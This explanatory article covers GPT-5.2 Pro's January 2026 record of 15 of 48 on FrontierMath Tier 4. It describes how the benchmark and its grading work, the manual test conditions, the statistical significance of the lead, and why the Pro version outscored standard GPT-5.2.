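# GPT-5.2 Pro's January 2026 record on FrontierMath Tier 4

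## What are FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPT-5.2 Pro?

GPT-5.2 Pro is a language model from the American company OpenAI, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is a private set of research-level mathematics problems. In January 2026 the model solved 15 of 48 problems in the set, or 31 percent. The previous best was 19 percent, and four of the 15 were problems that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

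Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. FrontierMath is its mathematical benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the earlier record.

### Why Epoch AI built FrontierMath

By late 2024 the leading models scored above 90 percent on GSM-8K and MATH, two older tests of school and competition problems, so these tests could no longer distinguish strong models from very strong ones. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced a harder test that November. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed hundreds of original problems, in fields ranging from number theory and real analysis to algebraic geometry and category theory. Epoch AI tested six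 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and let each one write and run code as it worked, but none solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

Several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the harder problems before the launch. Terence Tao thought that, in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps helped by an AI model and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw, none of which were in his area.

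The test's problems had to be new and unpublished, so that a model could not recall a solution from its training data, and a program had to be able to check every answer. OpenAI funded the work and has access to part of the problem set.

The original benchmark has 300 problems in three tiers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts 20 percent of the problems in Tier 1, at roughly undergraduate level, 40 percent in Tier 2, at graduate level, and 40 percent in Tier 3, at research level. These labels are loose, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the top of the same range as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

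Tier 4 came later as a separate set of 50 problems. Two are public samples, and the other 48 are private. Scores cover only the private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so each is worth about two percentage points. These counts are for version 1, which was in use in January 2026. Version 2, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, replaced it in June 2026 after a review found many faulty problems.

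### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

Epoch AI needed researchers to write problems at this level, and at first it had trouble finding them. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, recounts that early in 2025 the organisation offered mathematicians money for problems of a particular type. Many of them did not know who was contacting them, and either doubted that the offer was genuine or had no interest in the fee. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* gives the fee as $7,500 for every problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, failed to solve.

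To speed things up, Epoch AI held a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. About thirty mathematicians worked in groups on topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry, and Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists a judge for each field. Epoch AI expected every participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, and to strengthen it with colleagues from neighbouring areas. The judges also assessed problems that others had written earlier in the project. Participants received a $1,500 stipend plus travel and lodging, and signed a non-disclosure agreement about the problems. According to Scientific American, they had to communicate through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and pick up the questions in training.

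Under the rules Asok lists, each problem had to have a definite answer that a computer could verify, such as a large integer or an exact symbolic number. Random guesses and simple brute force had to have a negligible chance of success. If a problem's solution needed heavy computation, its author had to supply scripts that started from standard knowledge of the field and ran for less than an hour in total on ordinary hardware.

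Participants spent most of the first day watching models attempt the draft problems, and some drafts did not hold up. A model's working sometimes showed that it had reached the correct answer by solving a much simpler related problem, which Asok compares to a student getting the right answer on an exam for the wrong reason. The authors then reworked the problem to rule out the shortcut. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, says in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* that a small survey at the meeting tested whether participants could predict which problems had been hard for the models, and that they were not very good at it. Scientific American reported that by the end of the weekend the group had ten questions that o4-mini could not answer, which suggests that most of the fifty problems were commissioned outside the meeting.

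The problem writers tuned their problems against the models of spring 2025 and threw out many that those models could solve, so models of that generation scored very low partly because of this process. Later models were not used in it.

"Research-level" describes how much a solver has to know and work out. The problems were not open, since each author had to submit the answer with the question. Asok points out that in real research one often does not know whether a problem has a computable answer, and that merely knowing it can be solved may change everything. Most participants therefore saw their task as making suitable test problems, and one geometer found it quite difficult to make interesting ones under the rules. Many also said they would not count a correct answer from a model as understanding.

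### How a model submits an answer

Epoch AI normally tests a model through a scaffold, which is software that supplies the prompt, tools and limits and then collects the answer. For the January run of GPT-5.2 Pro, staff instead entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, but the problems and stored answers were the same. The steps below follow Epoch AI's published prompt.

1. The model receives the problem and the type of answer required, for example an integer.
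2. It reasons in text and may run Python code as often as it likes, for up to 30 seconds at a time. The code can use standard packages for algebra, number theory and graphs.
3. It has a budget of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At 660,000 tokens it has to submit something in its next message.
4. It submits a small Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input and returns the result.
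5. The scaffold runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds, and a program checks the result against the author's. A correct result earns one point. A wrong or missing one earns nothing.

Models are prompted to explain their reasoning before they answer, but only the answer is scored. A good idea with a slip at the end earns no partial credit, and a correct answer gets full credit even if the reasoning has a gap.

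The answers therefore have to be hard to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues require problems to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who hasn't done the mathematical work should have less than a 1 percent chance of getting the right value. One of the sample problems they published for the original tiers concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture, which is about how often the powers of a given whole number produce every non-zero remainder when divided by a prime. Another asks for a polynomial of degree 19 that meets a list of conditions.

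A much easier exercise, not taken from FrontierMath, shows how such a question works. How many subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000, including the empty set, have a sum divisible by 5?

There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 603 digits, so no computer can go through them one by one. A sum can leave five different remainders on division by 5, and these cannot all be equally common because 2²⁰⁰⁰ is not a multiple of 5. The answer is therefore not exactly a fifth of the subsets, even though no remainder looks more likely than the rest, and the solver has to work out which remainders occur more often.

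One way is to split the numbers into 400 blocks of five neighbours (1 to 5, 6 to 10, and so on) and first count the subsets that contain some but not all of the numbers in at least one block. In the first such block of a subset, we can move each chosen number one place along, with the last place wrapping round to the first. If the subset has *m* numbers in that block, each move raises the remainder of its sum on division by 5 by *m*, wrapping from 4 back to 0. Since *m* is 1, 2, 3 or 4, five moves give every remainder exactly once and return to the original subset. These subsets therefore fall into groups of five with one for each remainder, so exactly a fifth of them have a sum divisible by 5.

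That leaves the subsets made up entirely of whole blocks. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, one for each way of taking or leaving 400 blocks. Five neighbouring numbers always add up to a multiple of 5, so every one of these subsets counts. The total is

(2²⁰⁰⁰ − 2⁴⁰⁰)/5 + 2⁴⁰⁰ = (2²⁰⁰⁰ + 4 × 2⁴⁰⁰)/5.

The numbers 1 to 5 form one block, so the formula gives (32 + 8)/5 = 8, which anyone can confirm by writing out the 32 subsets.

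In the FrontierMath format, the model would submit a function with the single line `return (2**2000 + 4 * 2**400) // 5`, and the program would compare the 602-digit result with the stored integer. The obvious guess would score zero, even though it matches the true answer for roughly the first 480 digits.

The exercise would still fail Epoch AI's review, because it is a known puzzle and can be solved without the intended mathematics. A short program can take the numbers one at a time and keep five running totals, one for each remainder. After 2,000 steps it has the exact answer without any insight into blocks or symmetry, and the checker would accept it. A large answer rules out lucky guesses but not clever computations like this one, and the problem writers in Berkeley had to look for them problem by problem.

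### How hard the problems are for people

The evidence on how hard Tier 4 is for humans consists of estimates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says an expert might need weeks to solve a problem. One of the authors, Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, discussed his own problem in an interview published by Research in Poland (2025). Its answer is a very large number, and its written solution takes up 13 dense pages. Naskręcki thought that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach to a problem of this kind, and he doubted that any mathematician in the world could solve all fifty Tier 4 problems.

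These figures come from the people who wrote the problems, and they depend heavily on who is solving them. A specialist who has used the key technique before might be much faster than a good mathematician from another field.

Epoch AI once measured human performance on FrontierMath, but on the lower tiers. About forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch AI reports that the teams mostly solved between 13 and 26 percent, with an average of 19 percent. Together, the eight teams solved about 35 percent, counting every question that any team got right. o4-mini solved five of the same 23 questions, or 22 percent.

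The average team's score of 19 percent is unrelated to the 19 percent Tier 4 record that GPT-5.2 Pro broke, because the competition had no Tier 4 questions. About 70 percent of its questions came from Tier 3 and the rest from Tiers 1 and 2. The organisers chose questions that needed less background or suited the participants.

Even for the lower tiers, the human result is rough, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects and more time would probably have helped. Epoch AI tried to correct for the mix of difficulty, which raised the human scores to about 30 percent for a typical team and 52 percent for all teams together. But the same correction predicted that o4-mini would score 37 percent on the full benchmark, and it scored 19 percent, so the adjusted human scores are not very reliable. There is no measured human score on Tier 4 to compare with the 31 percent.

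### One attempt or many

The competition's 19 and 35 percent figures differ because they count attempts differently. The lower figure is for a typical team with one attempt at the questions, while the higher one counts a question as solved if any of eight teams got it right. The same distinction matters for language models, which may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single run, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N runs. Suppose a model takes a three-problem test twice, solving only problem A on the first run and only problem B on the second. Its pass@1 is 33 percent on each run, but its pass@2 is 67 percent because it solved two of the three problems across both runs.

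Something similar happened on Tier 4 with GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model. It solved six problems in each of two runs, but not all the same ones. Epoch AI counted eight different solved problems across the two runs, so pass@1 was 13 percent each time and pass@2 was 17 percent.

Running a model more times solves more problems, but the gains shrink. In a larger experiment on Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5. A single run solved 29 percent of the problems on average, and all 32 together solved 46 percent. Going from one run to two added more than five percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. The number of problems solved across many runs is meaningful on FrontierMath because guessing almost never works. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guessed at random would eventually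 get every question right at least once, and its pass@N would climb towards 100 percent.

Epoch AI also counts the problems that any model has solved on any recorded run. For Tier 4, that count was 13 before January 2026 and rose to 17 of 48 after the GPT-5.2 Pro run. GPT-5.2 Pro's 31 percent is a pass@1 score, from one pass through the 48 problems.

### The GPT-5.2 models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents Instant as the fast model for everyday questions and Thinking as the model for longer work such as coding, document analysis and step-by-step mathematics. Pro is for difficult questions where a better answer justifies a longer wait. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes Pro and Thinking as the company's strongest models for scientific and mathematical work.

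The Thinking model is called just `gpt-5.2` in the API, the interface that lets developers' programs send questions to a model directly. So when Epoch AI lists a score for "GPT-5.2 (high)" or "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)", it means Thinking, with the reasoning effort in brackets. Reasoning effort controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The top level, xhigh, was new with this release and is available for both Thinking and Pro.

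GPT-5.2 Pro costs twelve times as much per token as GPT-5.2 Thinking. At launch, OpenAI charged developers $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens for Pro, compared with $1.75 and $14 for Thinking.

OpenAI also published its own FrontierMath scores at the launch, for GPT-5.2 Thinking at maximum effort and with Python. It reported 40.3 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, up from 31.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The gain on Tier 4 was much smaller, from 12.5 to 14.6 percent, or about one more problem out of 48. OpenAI gave no FrontierMath score for Pro on any tier.

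## How was the test run, and how firm is the lead of 31 percent over 19?

Epoch AI reported a Tier 4 score for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI released the model. Staff first tried the standard scaffold, but requests through OpenAI's API timed out, so they entered the problems on the ChatGPT website by hand. Epoch AI labelled the result a "manual run" and said it was still working on the timeouts. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous record holder, was tested through its API. The gap between 31 and 19 percent may therefore be partly due to different test conditions, and it may also be partly due to luck, since the test has only 48 problems.

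### The standard scaffold

Models on the standard scaffold can run Python code but have no web search. The Python tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model has to import packages and define variables again each time. In the prompt, Epoch AI also advises the model to start with a high-level plan, summarise its findings from time to time, and check its answer against the conditions of the problem before submitting it.

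The million-token budget covers both input and output tokens. Epoch AI introduced it on 13 November 2025, raising the old limit tenfold because more and more models had been running out of tokens, and retested a selection of recent strong models.

A timeout occurs when a program stops waiting for a reply. Epoch AI did not say what caused the timeouts with GPT-5.2 Pro, though Pro models are designed to take a long time to respond. Such failures can badly distort a score. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems ran into API errors. Staff were short of time, so they sent those problems straight to scoring, which generally meant a zero, and Grok 4 finished with 2 percent. A scaffold run of GPT-5.2 Pro that included the timeouts could have understated the model's ability in the same way.

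### The run on the ChatGPT website

Epoch AI's announcement gives few details of the January procedure. It does not specify the prompt, the thinking setting, whether the model could search the web and run code, or how often staff tried again when no answer came back. The token limits cannot have applied, because the scaffold enforces them and staff were not using it.

The procedure was probably similar to that of two earlier manual tests. The better documented one is in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study that Google commissioned. Deep Think, a Google model that spends a lot of computation on each question, had no API at the time, so four evaluators entered all 350 FrontierMath problems in the Gemini app by hand over several days. They used a short prompt for each problem and asked no follow-up questions. They saved every response and took a screenshot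 to prove that the right mode was on, and a colleague checked the screenshots. If the model gave no response, they tried again up to ten times and used the first response they got. The model never responded to nine of the problems.

The prompt asked for the answer as a Python function, as on the scaffold, but Epoch AI graded more leniently than its program would have. In 19 cases Deep Think left out the function, duplicated it, gave it the wrong name or returned the wrong type of object. Staff read these responses and accepted the nine that clearly contained the right answer. Eight of these were on Tiers 1 to 3, and the ninth was one of the five Tier 4 problems that Deep Think was credited with solving. Epoch AI said it intended to grade other chat-only models by the same standard. GPT-5.2 Pro was not chat-only, because it had an API, and Epoch AI did not say whether it used this standard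 for the January run.

Staff ran the other manual test in October 2025, on GPT-5 Pro, Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. They again used a simple prompt in the companies' web apps and graded by hand. All three models could search the web and run code. Epoch AI considers web search fair on FrontierMath because the problems are private and a solver may look up published papers. If the January run followed the same pattern, GPT-5.2 Pro had a search tool that models on the scaffold lack.

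GPT-5 Pro was run once on the website and once on the scaffold, which makes it the best check on whether the website changes the score. It solved six problems in each run, four of them the same. This comparison shows no advantage for the website, but it covers only one model with a low score, and an advantage of two or three problems could easily have gone unnoticed.

Conditions can matter far more than that. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, search the literature, write code and review one another's work. Epoch AI staff again entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, without showing them to the developers. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens. It solved 23 of 48, or 48 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19 percent. This result shows that a Tier 4 score depends on a model's tools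 and limits as well as the model itself, but it can't be used to estimate how much GPT-5.2 Pro gained, because a team of agents that works for hours is very different from a chat website.

### The January scores

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved and four that none of them had. These counts reflect corrections to two faulty problems that staff found during the test.

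Gemini 3 Pro had solved nine problems (19 percent), six fewer than GPT-5.2 Pro. The next score in The Decoder's report was eight problems (17 percent), for the standard GPT-5.2 at the xhigh setting.

Reported scores for the standard version differ. In December OpenAI reported 14.6 percent, or seven problems. By March 2026 the benchmark table in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* listed 18.8 percent, or nine problems. Different test software, different runs and the January corrections could each shift a score by a problem, so a gap of one or two problems on Tier 4 means very little.

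### Gemini 3 Pro's three missing answers

API errors may have lowered the earlier record, Gemini 3 Pro's 19 percent. When Epoch AI tested that model, an unusual number of requests failed. Staff retried each failed problem at least ten times and marked it wrong if every attempt failed. Epoch AI lists three such problems on Tier 4, so Gemini 3 Pro answered only 45 of the 48. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 12 of 48, or 25 percent, and GPT-5.2 Pro's lead would have shrunk from six problems to three.

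Gemini 3 Pro solved 20 percent of the problems it answered. At that rate, it would have had about a 49 percent chance of solving at least one of the missing three, and less than a 1 percent chance of the extreme case, solving all three. The true chances may be lower, since long requests may fail more often and the hardest problems probably take longest. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 19 percent, which is some evidence that the errors did not lower Gemini 3 Pro's score much.

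Epoch AI switched to another way of testing when GPT-5.2 Pro ran into timeouts, but Gemini 3 Pro lost points for its technical failures.

### The 29.2 percent figure

An article by Saad Ullah on the website Aigazine describes a FrontierMath leaderboard on which GPT-5.2 Pro is first with a slightly lower score, 14 of 48, or 29.2 percent. The article is undated, but the newest models in it belong to the GPT-5.2 generation. Its scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) match the January ones, so only the top entry differs, by one problem.

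The leaderboard may have included only one of the two January corrections, each of which gave GPT-5.2 Pro a point. Or Epoch AI may have got the API working and run the model again, with a slightly different result. Neither explanation has been confirmed. The figure does not seem to have replaced the January score, since The Decoder's table from March 2026 still gives GPT-5.2 Pro 31.3 percent (15 of 48).

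### Could the lead be luck?

Epoch AI's announcement contains no test of statistical significance. The intervals and p-values below are original calculations from the published counts.

The 48 problems are a small sample of the research-level problems mathematicians could have written. Another 48 of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for each model. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with an observed score. The intervals in this table were calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula that works well for small samples.

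| Model | Solved | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% | 20% to 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% | 10% to 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 8 of 48 | 17% | 9% to 30% |

The intervals are wide, and those of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro overlap between 20 and 32 percent. But overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so testing the difference directly is better.

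The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers generally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If we treat the two scores as separate random samples of 48 problems each, the standard approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.16. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small numbers, gives 0.24. By either test, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of six problems.

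The error bars in the chart do not establish that the lead is real, although Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Pro hits 31% accuracy on FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark* concluded from them that it is. Epoch AI's benchmark page gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 19 percent plus or minus 6, and that margin matches one standard error, a common measure of the uncertainty in a score. With bars of this size, Gemini 3 Pro's would end at about 24.4 percent and GPT-5.2 Pro's would begin at about 24.6, so they would barely miss each other. But an interval of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about two times in three, and two such bars that barely miss each other correspond to a p-value of roughly 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

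### A comparison on the same problems

Both models faced the same 48 problems, and a test that treats their results as independent samples ignores this. The problems that both models solved, and the many that neither solved, don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the actual one.

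Epoch AI's announcement does not list which problems each model solved, but Gemini 3 Pro can have solved at most two that GPT-5.2 Pro missed. By the end of the January run, 17 problems had been solved by at least one model, and GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of them.

| Only Gemini 3 Pro solved | Both solved | Only GPT-5.2 Pro solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.07 |
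| 2 | 7 | 8 | 0.11 |

If Gemini 3 Pro solved nothing that GPT-5.2 Pro missed, then six problems were solved by only one of the models, and all six went to GPT-5.2 Pro. The chance of six fair coins all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 0.03. If Gemini 3 Pro solved two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed, the split was eight to two. The chance of ten fair coins splitting at least that unevenly, in either direction, is 112/1,024, or about 0.11.

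The lead thus passes the conventional threshold only if Gemini 3 Pro solved neither of the two problems. If the nine problems it solved were drawn at random from the 13 that earlier models had solved, the chance that it solved neither would be about 8 percent. The true chance is probably higher, because problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed are likely to be harder than average, which makes Gemini 3 Pro less likely to have solved them.

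The missing answers weaken the case further. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved one of the three problems that failed on API errors, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.06 instead of 0.03. It would be 0.125 with two and 0.25 with all three. The minimum would also rise to 0.06 if GPT-5.2 Pro had one fewer correct answer, either because the grading was lenient or because the 29.2 percent figure is right. The lead is statistically significant only under the most favourable reading of the counts, and changing the result of one problem could make it insignificant.

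The evidence for Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 (xhigh) is slightly stronger. The same reasoning gives p-values of about 0.02, 0.04 or 0.07, depending on whether GPT-5.2 (xhigh) solved none, one or two of the problems that Pro missed.

GPT-5.2 Pro probably has a real advantage over Gemini 3 Pro, even if the p-value is above 0.05, because in all three cases it solved most of the problems that only one of the two models solved. Later results also support this. In March 2026 its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38 percent on the same problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The observed gap is 12.5 percentage points, but the January data are compatible with a gap of only a few points or of more than 20.

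### What one run cannot show

GPT-5.2 Pro would probably not have solved exactly the same 15 problems on a second run. GPT-5 Pro's two runs give a rough idea of how much a score can change. They had the same score but disagreed on four problems, with each run solving two that the other missed. If chance decided which run solved each of the four, they would often split three to one, and the scores would then differ by two problems, or about four percentage points. GPT-5.2 Pro's score might vary somewhat more, since it solved more than twice as many problems and may have had more that it would solve on some runs but not others.

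Repeated runs of a later model show how many problems a model may solve on one run and miss on another. The Decoder's table lists GPT-5.4, the standard version of the next model, at 27.1 percent on Tier 4, or 13 problems. Epoch AI then ran it ten more times at the xhigh setting, and it solved 38 percent of the problems, or 18, at least once in those runs. It could therefore solve about five more problems than its ordinary score showed. No comparable set of runs exists for GPT-5.2 Pro, so nobody can tell from the January result which of its 15 solutions it could reproduce reliably and which it found by luck.

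This matters most for the four problems that no model had solved before. A problem can stay unsolved because it is beyond the earlier models, or because none of them happened to solve it in their few attempts. In one of its ten extra runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved until then, including the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. Record-keeping can also affect the count. In its study of Deep Think, Epoch AI acknowledged that an early run of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved a Tier 4 problem without anyone noticing at the time. With more runs, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 (xhigh) might have solved some of the four.

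## Why did the Pro version score nearly twice as high as standard GPT-5.2?

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, while standard GPT-5.2 at the xhigh setting solved eight. Four things could explain the gap. Pro spends more computation on each problem. It could probably search the web, which models on Epoch AI's scaffold cannot do. Staff tested it by hand on the ChatGPT website, where other conditions may have differed. And each model was run only once, so chance may have affected either score.

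Extra computation is probably the main cause, though search and luck may each have added one or two solved problems. The January scores cannot isolate the effect of each, because the model, the tools and the test setup all changed at once.

### What OpenAI has published about Pro

GPT-5.2 Pro is probably the same underlying model as GPT-5.2 Thinking, run with more computation per answer. OpenAI has not confirmed this for GPT-5.2, but it has for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 pro as a variant that thinks for longer and uses "parallel test-time compute", which means that the model runs several lines of work side by side while answering. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI explains that the Pro version is the ordinary thinking model in a setting that uses this method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes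 GPT-5.5 Pro in the same way.

OpenAI's developer page for the January model, *GPT-5.2 Pro*, covers only practical matters and doesn't explain where the extra computation goes. Some requests take several minutes, so OpenAI recommends a "background mode" to avoid timeouts. Developers can choose medium, high or xhigh reasoning effort.

Since GPT-5.6, a later model, Pro has been a mode that developers switch on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes it as applying more "model work" to a request before returning a single final answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, this mode is independent of reasoning effort, so a developer can run Pro at medium effort or the standard mode at xhigh.

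OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts Pro makes, whether they share intermediate results, or how the system arrives at one answer. It also has not explained why Pro costs twelve times as much per token as standard GPT-5.2, so the price difference doesn't show that Pro makes twelve attempts.

Published descriptions of similar systems suggest what Pro may be doing. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* quotes xAI's description of Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents that work in parallel and then evaluate one another's outputs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) calls the general approach "parallel thinking", in which a model writes several solutions and then picks one or combines them. A known weakness is that the solutions may be too similar, because the model writes each one with no indication that it will be part of a group.

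### How much repeated attempts can add

If Pro makes several attempts at each problem, repeated runs of a standard model can show roughly how much the extra attempts could help. The most detailed data come from Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
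| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50 percent. As a check, it gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems the model had never solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Repeated attempts thus help mostly with problems that a model already solves some of the time.

The runs used medium reasoning effort. Epoch AI had meant to use high, but a software bug changed the setting. The change probably had little effect on the scores, since GPT-5 scored 27 percent at high effort and 25 percent at medium on the standard scaffold of the time, which had a lower token limit.

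A hundred failures do not prove that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. Improving its accuracy on each step would help far more than extra attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per step, it would solve the problem about once in nine attempts.

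Pro could gain in this second way too, by thinking for longer and catching more of its own mistakes. It is unclear which kind of computation helps more. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two methods on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American math competition. In one, the most common answer from separate attempts was used. In the other, the model answered again, or reviewed and improved its last answer, for eight rounds. Separate attempts did better, especially with the Qwen3 models. But the study used openly available models and much easier problems than those in Tier 4, and asking for a new answer is different from letting a model think longer before its first one.

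### Ten runs of GPT-5.4 against one run of Pro

The best evidence on Tier 4 itself comes from the next generation, GPT-5.4. Epoch AI ran the standard model ten more times, and it solved 18 problems, or 38 percent, in at least one of those runs (its pass@10). GPT-5.4 Pro had reached the same score in a single run.

Pro's higher score is what we would expect if it makes several attempts internally and usually selects the right one. The standard model solves somewhat different problems on each run, so Pro would solve many of them in a single run.

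The match is suggestive, but Epoch AI chose to make ten runs, and OpenAI has not said that Pro makes ten attempts. With five runs or twenty, the standard model's total might have been different. The two sets of 18 solved problems also differ. The standard model solved Bartosz Naskręcki's problem, which Pro had missed, so Pro must have solved at least one problem that the standard model missed in all ten runs.

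Pro's task is also harder than the one pass@10 measures, because Pro must submit a single answer, while pass@10 gives credit if any of ten answers is right. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that a system cannot generally reach its pass@N score in practice, because picking the correct attempt would require knowing the answer in advance.

A common substitute is to choose the answer that comes up most often. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and gets the right answer three times. The right answer wins if the seven wrong answers are all different, but loses if five of them come from the same mistake. Voting could work fairly well on Tier 4, where answers are often very large numbers and unrelated errors rarely agree. But it would usually fail on a problem like Naskręcki's, which GPT-5.4 solved in only one of ten runs, because the correct answer would have a single vote. Pro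 may use a better method, such as checking each solution, but OpenAI has not said.

### Pro's advantage on other tests

Repeated attempts alone might not explain the whole gap in January. Ten runs raised GPT-5.4's Tier 4 total from 13 problems to 18, a factor of about 1.4, and 32 runs raised GPT-5's total on Tiers 1 to 3 by a factor of about 1.6. Similar gains would have raised standard GPT-5.2's total from eight problems to between 11 and 13, short of Pro's 15. This comparison is rough because it uses different models and tiers, and it also depends on the starting total. A later table gave standard GPT-5.2 nine problems, which would become 12 to 14.

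Pro's lead is often much smaller. In a table that The Decoder published in March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 47.6 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0 percent. That 2.4-point gain is less than half of what GPT-5 gained on those tiers from a second run. If Pro does make many attempts, it evidently doesn't get all of the possible gain from them.

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-5.2 compare Pro and Thinking with the same tools and mostly at the same reasoning effort. The tests include Humanity's Last Exam (a broad set of expert-level questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and BrowseComp (finding obscure information online).

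| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.5% | 36.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and Python | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| BrowseComp | 65.8% | 77.9% |

Pro was ahead on all four, so its extra computation helps when the tools are the same. But the gains without tools were small, and a model that already scores 92 percent has little room to improve. None of these tests is similar enough to Tier 4 to predict how large the gain should be there.

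On Humanity's Last Exam, search and Python together added 11 points to the Thinking model's score, while switching to Pro without tools added only two. Pro's lead over Thinking was larger when both models had tools, and largest on BrowseComp, which depends on searching. If GPT-5.2 Pro had web search in January, search and extra computation may have made each other more effective.

### Web search

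No FrontierMath problem can be solved just by looking up the answer, but Epoch AI expects search to help with some of them because they require adapting fairly obscure results. In October 2025, it compared 127 earlier runs on Tiers 1 to 3, divided into six groups. Together the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, 140 of them in at least two groups. But in 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

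Epoch AI attributed this to search and described ChatGPT Agent as the only model in the comparison that had it. But Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could also search the web, according to Epoch AI's own study of that model, and in its single run it solved two problems that no other model did. The two systems with search accounted for 16 of the 25 problems solved in only one group, although they made just 17 of the 127 runs.

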